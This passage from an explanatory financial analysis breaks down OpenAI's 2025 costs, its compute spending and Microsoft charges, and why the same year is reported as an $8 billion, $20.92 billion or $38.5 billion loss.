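The best audited evidence is the amount that Microsoft charged OpenAI for the year, which Zitron lists by cost line.

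| Cost line, 2025 | Charged by Microsoft ($bn) | Share of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 10.59 | 55% |
| Cost of revenue | 6.05 | 81% |
| Sales and marketing | 0.53 | 9% |
| General and administrative | 0.04 | 3% |
| Total | 17.2 | 51% |

Some reposts misprint the administrative amount as $420 million instead of $42 million. The four lines would then add up to $17.6 billion, which doesn't match Zitron's total.

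Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, which makes it a *related party*, meaning its ties to OpenAI could affect the terms of their deals. US accounting rules require companies to disclose large transactions with related parties but not with ordinary suppliers, which is probably why the documents cover Microsoft in such detail. The totals don't show whether Microsoft charged a market price, so OpenAI's loss could be smaller or larger than it would have been with an unrelated supplier.

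The $17.2 billion is OpenAI's cost for the year, not the cash it paid. At the end of December, OpenAI still owed Microsoft $3.64 billion, about two and a half months of its average 2025 bill. It also covered part of its computing with credits from Microsoft, which the Financial Times counts among the year's non-cash costs, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026).

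### What the Microsoft total includes and leaves out

Zitron believes the research charges most likely paid for training, but he describes the total only as payment for services. Renting data centres is by far the largest service Microsoft provides to OpenAI. The total may also include OpenAI's revenue share, which could be as much as $2.6 billion. Purchases such as office software, data storage and technical support could account for some of the rest.

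The total also leaves out some of the computing behind OpenAI's products. When a business bought access to an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2025, Microsoft ran the model at its own expense, and OpenAI recorded its share of the revenue but none of the computing cost. Epoch AI estimates that this computing equaled at most about a quarter of the capacity OpenAI rented for itself. The arrangement ended in April 2026, when the companies renegotiated and OpenAI gave up its share of the revenue from those sales.

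Payments to other suppliers are missing too. When OpenAI announced a funding round in 2026, it named Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave and Google as its cloud providers but didn't say how much it paid each. Google signed with OpenAI in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft seems to have eased soon after 2025. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*, which draws on The Information's review of OpenAI's financial statements, reports that about 72% of cost of revenue goes to related parties such as Microsoft. That figure probably describes the first quarter of 2026, because Microsoft alone received 81% in 2025. If so, Microsoft's share had fallen by at least nine percentage points. OpenAI may have been moving some of the work of serving users to newer suppliers.

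Much of the rent ultimately pays for Nvidia chips, whichever cloud company collects it. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia wrote that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed meaningfully to its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words, and Epoch AI thinks Nvidia very likely meant OpenAI.

### Estimates of total spending on compute

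OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. The 2025 figure is supposed to cover every supplier, but it is $0.9 billion less than the audited $17.2 billion bill from Microsoft alone.

The simplest explanation is that part of Microsoft's bill wasn't for computing. If the bill included the full revenue share, about $14.6 billion was left for computing and other services, and OpenAI could have paid $1.7 billion to CoreWeave, Oracle, Google and other suppliers without exceeding the reported total of $16.3 billion. If the revenue share was paid at the lower rate of 10.6%, those suppliers would have received only about $0.5 billion. The reported total may instead leave out computing that OpenAI paid for with credits. The true total would then be higher, and more of it could have gone to other suppliers.

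The amount of hardware OpenAI used provides a separate check:

Cost = average number of chips × 8,760 hours × price per chip-hour

OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it rents, which grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to an estimated 1.9 gigawatts a year later. Epoch AI converts these capacities into the equivalent of 384,000 and 1.74 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. If the fleet grew at a steady percentage rate, it averaged about 900,000 chips over the year. At $2 per chip-hour, renting them would have cost $15.7 billion.

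The result is close to the reported $16.3 billion, but it depends heavily on the assumed price. The estimate falls to $11.8 billion at $1.50 an hour and rises to $19.7 billion at $2.50. Epoch AI also used reported spending to estimate the number of chips, arriving at 1.64 million at the end of 2025. The close match makes it unlikely that the reported spending is wrong by a factor of two, but it can't rule out an error of one or two billion dollars.

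Different ways of counting give different shares of the year's total costs:

| Way of counting compute in 2025 | Amount ($bn) | Share of total costs |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's research and cost of revenue charges, minus a full revenue share | 14.0 | 41% |
| Cloud spending reported in the press | 16.3 | 48% |
| Separate estimates for research and inference, added together | 16.7 | 49% |
| Everything Microsoft charged | 17.2 | 51% |
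| High case | 21.6 | 64% |

The lowest figure rests on the assumption that OpenAI used no other supplier, which is certainly wrong. The $16.7 billion is the sum of the $8.3 billion that Sevilla and colleagues estimated for research computing and the $8.4 billion that OpenAI forecast for inference. It is probably based on some of the same press reports as the $16.3 billion, so the similarity between them is only weak evidence that either is right.

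The high case counts all of Microsoft's research charges as research computing, then adds the full cost of inference and the entire $2.6 billion of research spending that outside estimates leave unexplained. That is possible but unlikely, because the result is about $5 billion above the reported total. A range of 45% to 55% seems reasonable, and only a large unreported bill from another supplier would push the share much higher.

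By these estimates, compute also accounts for slightly less than half of the growth in costs. Reported cloud spending rose by $9.5 billion from 2024 to 2025, which is 44% of the $21.5 billion increase in total costs. The 2024 figure matches the breakdown in which Epoch AI doubled the reported cost of research computing. Without that adjustment, compute's share of the increase is 49%.

Other costs therefore mattered about as much as computing, which sets OpenAI apart from Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's 2025 costs at $9.7 billion, with $6.8 billion for computing, a share of 70%. The two companies compare as follows:

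| Dollars per dollar of 2025 revenue | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| All other costs | 1.35 | 0.64 |
| Total | 2.60 | 2.16 |

(The Anthropic column doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.) Relative to revenue, OpenAI spent less than Anthropic on computing but twice as much on everything else. Stock pay may explain some of that difference. Epoch AI derived Anthropic's total from a projected loss before interest, tax and depreciation, and companies often leave stock pay out of that measure. Removing the $6 billion of stock awards that Sevilla and colleagues estimated for OpenAI would lower its other costs to about 90 cents per dollar of revenue, still well above Anthropic's 64 cents.

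### Renting and owning

OpenAI's choice to rent affects when its computing costs appear in the accounts, because a company records rent in full straight away but spreads the price of chips it owns over several years, as depreciation. Suppose one company buys $10 billion of chips at the start of the year and writes them off over five years, while another pays $10 billion in rent that year:

| Billions of US dollars | Buys chips | Rents chips |
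|---|---|---|
| Cash paid in the first year | 10 | 10 |
| Cost recorded in the first year | 2 | 10 |
| Cost recorded in each of the next four years | 2 | 0, unless it rents again |
| Total recorded over five years | 10 | 10 |

Both companies spend the same amount of cash in the first year, but the renter's operating loss is $8 billion larger. If OpenAI had spent its $16.3 billion on chips and recorded only a fifth of that as an expense in 2025, its operating loss would have been about $7.9 billion instead of $20.92 billion.

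How much renting added to the loss depends on what it would have cost OpenAI to own the capacity it actually used, so it was not necessarily $13 billion. Ten billion dollars rents a much larger fleet for one year than it buys, although a buyer can keep using its fleet.

As a rough estimate, owning data centres instead of renting computing power would have reduced OpenAI's 2025 operating loss by perhaps $3 billion to $5 billion. *Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026) puts the cost of building AI data centres at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, including the chips. If its capacity grew at a steady percentage rate, OpenAI used about 1.1 gigawatts on average in 2025, which would have cost about $56 billion to build. Writing that off over five years gives $11 billion for 2025, plus electricity, repairs and staff. Interest on borrowed money would have offset some of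 the saving, but companies record interest below the operating loss.

Even this smaller saving depends on how long the chips stay useful. Data centre buildings last for decades, so a five-year life is too short for the part of the $56 billion spent on them. But if rapid improvements in chips forced OpenAI to write off the whole amount in three years, the annual cost would be $19 billion, more than it paid in rent.

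OpenAI also couldn't have afforded to own the computing capacity it used. At $50 billion a gigawatt, its capacity at the end of 2025 would have cost about $95 billion, nearly twice its total assets. Renting let it expand without raising that money first, but exposed it to price changes. Epoch AI reports that the hourly rental price of AI chips rose about 30% in 2026, although long-term contracts should have protected OpenAI on the capacity it had already reserved.

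The first-quarter figures for 2026 fit a company that rents almost everything. OpenAI had $46 million of capital expenditure, no debt, and less than $750 million of lease liabilities on 31 March, according to The Next Web. US accounting rules require companies to record most long leases as liabilities, but a contract counts as a lease only if it gives the customer control over particular equipment. A contract for a set amount of computing, on whichever servers the supplier chooses, usually counts as a service, so the future payments stay off the balance sheet. The low lease figure suggests that OpenAI treats most of its cloud deals this way.

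The Next Web argues that such a light balance sheet should make investors look more closely, because OpenAI also had about $665 billion of purchase commitments, mostly for compute. This is a reasonable concern about future obligations, but the 2025 loss already includes the rent for the computing OpenAI used that year, as part of the four cost lines.

### Data centres that were not yet a cost in 2025

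OpenAI announced computing deals in 2025 that were many times larger than anything in its accounts for the year. It committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services from Microsoft, almost 15 times what Microsoft charged it in 2025. It also agreed with the chipmaker Broadcom to deploy 10 gigawatts of custom chips, starting in the second half of 2026. These deals can explain very little of the 2025 loss, though people sometimes cite them among the reasons for OpenAI's losses.

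A commitment becomes a cost when the supplier makes the computing available. If OpenAI signs a contract in October 2025 for servers that cost $10 billion a year from January 2027, it records no cost in 2025 or 2026 and $10 billion in 2027. If it pays a deposit, the deposit is an asset until the service begins. Once the servers are ready, OpenAI records any minimum payment in the contract as a cost, even if it doesn't use them. So if a company signs too many contracts, the excess cost appears in its accounts only years later.

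Little of this planned spending had reached the accounts by the end of 2025. OpenAI was then using 1.9 gigawatts, about 6% of the 30 gigawatts it told investors it planned to have by 2030, according to Parekh. The $665 billion of commitments was about 40 times its reported computing costs for 2025. Spread evenly over ten years, it would still come to about $66 billion a year, about four times the 2025 amount.

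Not all of the $665 billion is necessarily binding. The Next Web calls it purchase commitments, but Parekh says it was OpenAI's earlier forecast of its spending on compute through 2030, which the company has since raised to about $750 billion. The difference matters because OpenAI can revise a forecast freely but might have to pay a lot to get out of a contract. The Next Web may well be right, since The Information had reviewed the financial statements, and companies disclose large purchase commitments in the notes. But it would be an odd coincidence for the contracts and the forecast to come to the same amount.

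Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI gave investors a compute target of about $600 billion in February 2026 and $856 billion in a July presentation. In that presentation, OpenAI also projected a smaller cash burn than before, $278 billion. Spending more on compute while burning less cash requires higher revenue, cuts elsewhere or later payment to suppliers. The $856 billion target is also higher than the $750 billion that Parekh gave in September, so the totals may cover different periods or kinds of spending.

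Even if OpenAI added no more chips in 2026, renting its year-end 2025 fleet of 1.74 million H100 equivalents for a full year would cost about $30 billion at $2 per chip-hour. That is nearly twice what it spent on compute in 2025. OpenAI did intend to add more chips, and Brockman testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI notes is triple the 2025 amount.

If that forecast holds, compute will make up a larger share of OpenAI's costs in 2026 than it did in 2025. Total costs for the first nine months were about $57.5 billion, and a fourth quarter like the third would bring the year's total to $81 billion. Compute would then account for about 62% of the total.

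## Why the same year is also reported as an $8 billion and a $38.5 billion loss

The $20.92 billion operating loss covers everything OpenAI spent on running its business in 2025, including rented computing power. Journalists have also reported losses of $38.5 billion and $8 billion for that year. The $38.5 billion figure includes a large accounting charge for the rising value of investors' rights and leaves out the part of the loss that belongs to other owners. The $8 billion figure excludes costs that OpenAI did not pay in cash and probably measures how much cash the company used up.

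### From $20.92 billion to $38.53 billion

The figures that Zitron published are enough to trace the path from the operating loss to the final one in both years.

| Billions of US dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |
| Change in value of convertible interests and warrants | not listed | +41.55 |
| Other items, net (derived) | +0.06 | −2.12 |
| Net loss | 8.84 | 60.35 |
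| Assigned to "noncontrolling members capital" | −3.74 | −17.87 |
| Assigned to "redeemable noncontrolling interests" | not listed | −3.95 |
| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | 5.09 | 38.53 |

The $2.12 billion of other income in 2025 is the amount needed to make the column add up. Zitron mentions interest as one part of it, but interest probably doesn't account for the full amount. OpenAI held $17.5 billion in cash and securities in mid-2025, according to the Cyprus Mail (2025), and $40 billion at year-end. Even at a 4% return, an average balance of $25 billion would have earned only $1 billion.

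The next step divides the net loss among OpenAI's owners. Zitron wrote that he did not know what the two deductions meant, and capefearadvisors also found no explanation of them. Under the general accounting rule, a parent company that controls a subsidiary but owns only 60% of it includes all of the subsidiary's revenue and costs in its accounts. If the subsidiary loses $10 million, the accounts show the full $10 million and then assign $4 million to the other owners. In the labels, "members" are the owners of a limited liability company, which was the legal form of OpenAI's main operating business before the restructuring. "Redeemable" interests are stakes that the company may have to buy back in some circumstances.

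Assigning $21.82 billion of the net loss to other owners divided the loss without saving OpenAI any money. The other owners' share fell from 42% in 2024 to 36% in 2025, so the attributable loss rose slightly faster than the full net loss, 7.6 times compared with 6.8 times. The attributable loss is therefore a poor guide to how OpenAI's spending changed, even apart from the revaluation.

### Why a rising valuation created a charge

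Start-ups usually raise money by selling preferred stock, but OpenAI's unusual structure ruled that out. MoFo, the law firm that advised SoftBank on its investment, says the two sides instead negotiated a purpose-built instrument called a convertible interest right. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* says these rights would convert into preferred shares of a new company once OpenAI met certain conditions. Holders of the preferred shares would be entitled to their original investment back before ordinary shareholders received anything, and the shares would turn into common stock if the company went public.

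The Financial Times explains that US accounting rules treated the rights as liabilities, and OpenAI had to revalue them periodically as its own valuation rose. Suppose an investor pays $10 billion for rights to 4% of a company worth $250 billion. If the company's valuation doubles, it owes shares worth $20 billion in return for the $10 billion it received, so it records a $10 billion charge. If the valuation falls, it records a gain. If the investor had bought ordinary shares, the company would have recorded neither a charge nor a gain.

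Warrants make up the rest of the $41.55 billion item. They let the holder buy shares at a fixed price, so they also become more valuable as the share price rises.

The charge reflects a real transfer of value, because earlier owners gave up a stake that later rose in value. But OpenAI did not spend any of it on chips, staff or advertising. The charge would also have been smaller if OpenAI's prospects had worsened, which makes it a strange measure of how badly the business was doing.

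Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Growing Fast. Its Losses Are Growing Faster* incorrectly says that investors received the rights when OpenAI became a for-profit company. They received them before that restructuring, which took place in October 2025, and the charge built up while they held them. OpenAI had a net loss of $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, and more than half of it came from revaluing these rights, according to MEXC's *OpenAI Burns $2.5B Cash, Seeks $30B More After Massive Half-Year Loss* (2025).

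**The gap between $30 billion and $41.55 billion.** The Financial Times' source described a charge of roughly $30 billion, over $11 billion less than the amount in the statements. There are at least three plausible reasons:

- The source may have meant only the convertible interests, and the rest of the $41.55 billion came from warrants.
- The source may have meant only OpenAI's share of the charge. If other owners bore 36% of it, as they did of the whole net loss, OpenAI's share was about $26.5 billion.
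- The source may have meant only the last revaluation, around the time of the restructuring. heise's *Microsoft quarterly report reveals double-digit billion loss at OpenAI* puts the loss for July to September at up to $12.1 billion. Subtracting that and the first-half loss from $60.35 billion leaves about $35 billion for the last quarter. Perhaps $7 billion of that was an operating loss, which leaves $28 billion.

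OpenAI's share of the charge seems the most likely explanation, because the source was explaining why the *attributable* loss had risen from $5 billion to $39 billion. But all three calculations are rough, and the quarterly one combines figures that may measure the loss differently.

The source also said the charge was not expected to recur after the restructuring. However, The Decoder reports another $12.4 billion charge from revaluing investor rights in the first quarter of 2026, which raised that quarter's net loss to more than $21.3 billion. Some rights or warrants must still have counted as liabilities, or OpenAI must have issued new ones.

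### What the $8 billion figure measures

The Financial Times' source put OpenAI's 2025 loss at $8 billion, excluding the revaluation charge and other non-cash expenses, including stock-based compensation and computing credits from Microsoft. The newspaper does not say which loss figure the source adjusted to get $8 billion.

Some reports subtracted only the revaluation from the attributable loss. The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $34 billion last year* subtracts $30 billion from $39 billion and gets roughly $8 billion. *Leaked financial docs show OpenAI is losing billions of dollars a year* also presents $8 billion as the net loss without that charge. Subtracting $30 billion from $38.5 billion gives $8.5 billion, which is close to $8 billion but leaves only about $0.5 billion for the other costs that the source said were excluded. Stock pay alone was $2.5 billion in the first six months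 of the year, and removing just that amount would lower the loss to $6 billion.

This reading also combines a loss that excludes other owners' share with a charge that may include it. Without the full $41.55 billion charge, OpenAI's net loss was $18.8 billion before other owners' share was taken out. If they bore 36% of it, OpenAI's share was about $12 billion. Subtracting 64% of the roughly $6 billion in stock pay gives $8.2 billion, close to the source's figure. But that would mean OpenAI used almost no computing credits, which the source specifically mentioned.

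Another approach starts from the operating loss, which never included the revaluation. Getting from $20.92 billion to $8 billion then requires $12.9 billion of costs that took no cash in 2025. That is a lot, but The Manila Times' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030* (2026), published before the leak, supports it. Citing Reuters, it says OpenAI "spent $8 billion" in 2025, less than its $9 billion target.

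"Spent" most likely means *cash burn*, the amount by which the cash a company pays out exceeds the cash it takes in from its business. It cannot mean all of OpenAI's spending, because the company's total costs were about $34 billion. The Cyprus Mail also reported that OpenAI "spent" $2.5 billion in the first half of 2025, and The Information calls that amount cash burn.

The evidence therefore suggests that the $8 billion figure is the operating loss with about $13 billion of costs excluded. It is probably the same as OpenAI's cash burn, or close to it, although the two measures differ. For instance, leaving a bill unpaid lowers this year's cash burn, but the bill is still an ordinary cost that OpenAI will have to pay. The source may have loosely described a cash figure as a loss.

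### What made up the $12.9 billion

Comparing operating losses with cash burn in other periods shows whether a gap this large is unusual. Digitimes reports the operating loss for the first half of 2025, and the second-half figures are the full-year figures minus the first-half ones. Stock pay for the full year is an estimate.

| Billions of US dollars | Operating loss | Cash burn | Difference | Stock pay | Still unexplained |
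|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 7.8 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| July–December 2025 | 13.1 | 5.5 | 7.6 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| All of 2025 | 20.9 | 8.0 | 12.9 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| January–March 2026 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 5.6 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

The operating loss was between 2.4 and 3.1 times the cash burn in every period, so the gap between them in 2025 was typical. Stock pay accounts for a little under half of the 2025 gap.

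When OpenAI gives an employee $1 million in shares to be earned over four years, it typically records $250,000 of stock-based compensation expense each year. The expense appears in the same cost lines as the employee's salary, so most stock-based compensation probably falls under research and development.

The Information reported in the summer of 2025 that OpenAI had told investors its stock pay rose more than fivefold in 2024, to $4.4 billion, or 119% of revenue. The company expected stock pay to fall to 45% of revenue in 2025, which would be $5.9 billion based on its actual revenue. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, gives an average of $1.5 million in stock pay for each of roughly 4,000 employees, or $6 billion in total. This total may be slightly high, because OpenAI only reached 4,000 employees towards the end of the year. The two estimates may also come from the same investor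 documents.

Quarterly figures provide a better check. Stock pay topped $2.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than double the amount a year earlier, so it was probably a little over $1.1 billion in the first quarter of 2025. The total for the first half of 2025 was $2.5 billion, which leaves close to $1.4 billion for the second quarter. If stock pay then grew steadily to $2.3 billion, it was about $1.6 billion in the third quarter and $1.9 billion in the fourth, or about $6 billion for the year.

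At that level, stock pay was about 18% of total costs and equal to 29% of the operating loss. It explains much less of the *growth* in the loss, because it rose by only $1.6 billion from 2024 while total costs rose by $21.5 billion. Excluding stock pay reduces the 2025 operating loss to $14.9 billion, but that is about 3.4 times the 2024 figure of $4.4 billion, compared with 2.4 times when stock pay is included.

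Microsoft committed $13 billion to OpenAI and provided part of it as prepaid credits for its cloud. No published source shows how much of OpenAI's $17.2 billion Microsoft bill for 2025 these credits covered.

Microsoft's filings suggest that the credits were close to running out. Microsoft had provided $11.6 billion of the $13 billion by the end of September 2025, according to Zitron, and $11.7 billion by the end of December, according to Game Industry Library (2026). OpenAI used at most about $0.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025 if Microsoft counts credits as provided when OpenAI uses them, but it could have used much more from an older balance if Microsoft counts them when it grants them.

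Credits are unlikely to explain the whole $6.9 billion that remains after stock pay. If they did, OpenAI would have used more than half of everything Microsoft had committed since first investing in 2019 in a single year. The gap also persisted into 2026, when at most $1.3 billion of Microsoft's commitment was still outstanding.

Timing differences could explain much of the rest. OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of 2025. If it had owed $1.5 billion a year earlier, about $2.1 billion of the year's costs would not yet have counted as cash burn. Customers who pay for a year in advance also reduce cash burn, because the money arrives before OpenAI can count it as revenue. If OpenAI includes interest income in its cash burn figure, that would explain more of the difference.

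**Acquisitions paid in shares.** In May 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy io Products, a hardware start-up co-founded by the designer Jony Ive, in a deal valued at about $6.5 billion and paid in shares. The leaked figures do not show how OpenAI recorded the purchase, and accounting rules allow very different results depending on what it bought:

| What OpenAI bought | How it records the shares | Effect on the 2025 operating loss |
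|---|---|---|
| A working business | Mostly as an asset, including goodwill (the price paid above the value of identifiable assets) | Little or none |
| Unfinished research with no other use, but no working business | As research and development expense straight away | Up to the full value |
| The future work of founders and staff, who must stay to keep their shares | As stock pay over several years | One part each year |

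A single deal can combine these. Research and development costs were $5.8 billion higher in the second half of 2025, when the deal closed, than in the first. An immediate write-off could explain part of that increase and part of the gap between the operating loss and cash burn. But outside estimates leave only about $2.6 billion of the year's research costs unexplained, so the whole price could have been written off only if those estimates are too high.

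The balance sheet doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI had just over $50 billion of assets at the end of the year, including $40 billion of cash and securities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI burned $3.7bn in the first quarter, The Information reports*. The remaining $10 billion or so could include a $6.5 billion asset from io, leaving about $3.5 billion for equipment, unpaid customer bills and other purchases. The Financial Times' source did not mention acquisitions, though the phrase "such as" means the list may not be complete.

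### The November 2025 plan and cash burn

In summer 2025, OpenAI shared a plan with investors that projected a $9 billion loss, and Fortune reported the plan that November. *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith, 2025) calls this a net loss, but the plan probably counted only cash spending. OpenAI's results for the first half of 2025 support that interpretation.

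Only OpenAI's cash burn, at $2.5 billion for the first half of the year, was consistent with a $9 billion total. The $9 billion cannot have been a net loss in the accounting sense, because the net loss had already reached $13.5 billion by the end of June, and OpenAI would have needed a $4.5 billion profit in the second half to meet the plan. The operating loss was $7.8 billion in the first half, which would have left room for only $1.2 billion more in the rest of the year.

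OpenAI spent slightly less cash than planned. It burned about $8 billion on top of its $13.07 billion in revenue, so its cash spending was roughly $21 billion, compared with the planned $22 billion. Nearly all of the apparent $12 billion overrun therefore comes from costs the plan excluded.

Not everything in 2025 went to plan, however. Inference cost $1.8 billion more than OpenAI had forecast in the summer, so the company must have saved money elsewhere, delayed some payments or collected more cash from customers than expected, though the cash total does not show which.

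Cash burn is the best of these measures for judging how long OpenAI can keep operating without new funding. OpenAI ended 2025 with about $25 billion of cash and $15 billion of securities, which a company can usually sell quickly. Together, they would have lasted five years at the 2025 rate of cash burn, or about 19 months at the $25 billion a year that OpenAI forecast for 2026. capefearadvisors concludes that OpenAI had roughly a year left because it leaves out the securities and compares the cash with the $20.92 billion operating loss, which includes costs that did not use cash.

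OpenAI's forecasts of its cash burn in later years have also risen sharply. Smith cites a projected total of $115 billion through 2029. In early 2026, the company raised its forecast of cumulative burn through 2030 by about $111 billion, The Decoder reports. This may be partly because OpenAI must now pay cash for costs it once covered with credits, but growth in its computing needs is a far larger factor.

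### Whether to leave stock pay out

Gizmodo writes that the $8 billion is what remains after removing costs that should occur only once, but most of the $12.9 billion removed does not fit that description. Stock pay recurs: OpenAI recorded $4.4 billion of it in 2024, about $6 billion in 2025 and $7.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Computing credits do run out, but OpenAI will still need the computing and will have to pay cash for it.

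It is still reasonable to report a loss figure without stock pay, because giving employees shares does not reduce the cash available for cloud bills. The recorded cost of those shares also depends on an estimated share price, so a higher valuation can make new awards more expensive even if employees do the same work. An investor who wants to know when OpenAI will need to raise money again learns more from its cash burn than from its operating loss.

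The cost to existing shareholders also looks small relative to the company's value. If OpenAI was worth $500 billion, $6 billion of new shares gave employees 1.2% of the company. A company whose valuation is rising quickly can issue shares like this for years while its existing shareholders still get richer.

But employees accept shares because they expect to sell them. If OpenAI stopped granting shares, it would have to pay much higher salaries or lose staff to companies such as Meta. Existing investors bear the cost of these grants, because each new share reduces their portion of any future profit. The Information warned in the summer of 2025 that higher pay for researchers could further dilute investors.

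OpenAI's stock pay is also unusually large. TechSpot, citing the pay research firm Equilar, puts it at a projected 46% of 2025 revenue, compared with 33% at Palantir in 2020, 15% at Google before its listing and 6% at Facebook. The average for technology companies before a listing was about 6%. Leaving out stock pay removes more than a quarter of OpenAI's operating loss, while it changes the result only a little at an average company.

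The case for leaving out stock compensation also depends on a high share price. If OpenAI's valuation fell by half, it would have to give employees twice as many shares to provide the same pay, or pay them partly in cash. Raising money from investors would become harder at the same time.

The cost of running OpenAI in 2025 should include stock pay and computing credits, because researchers did the work and Microsoft's data centres ran the computing, however OpenAI paid for them. Of the three figures, only the operating loss includes those costs and leaves out the revaluation of investors' rights.
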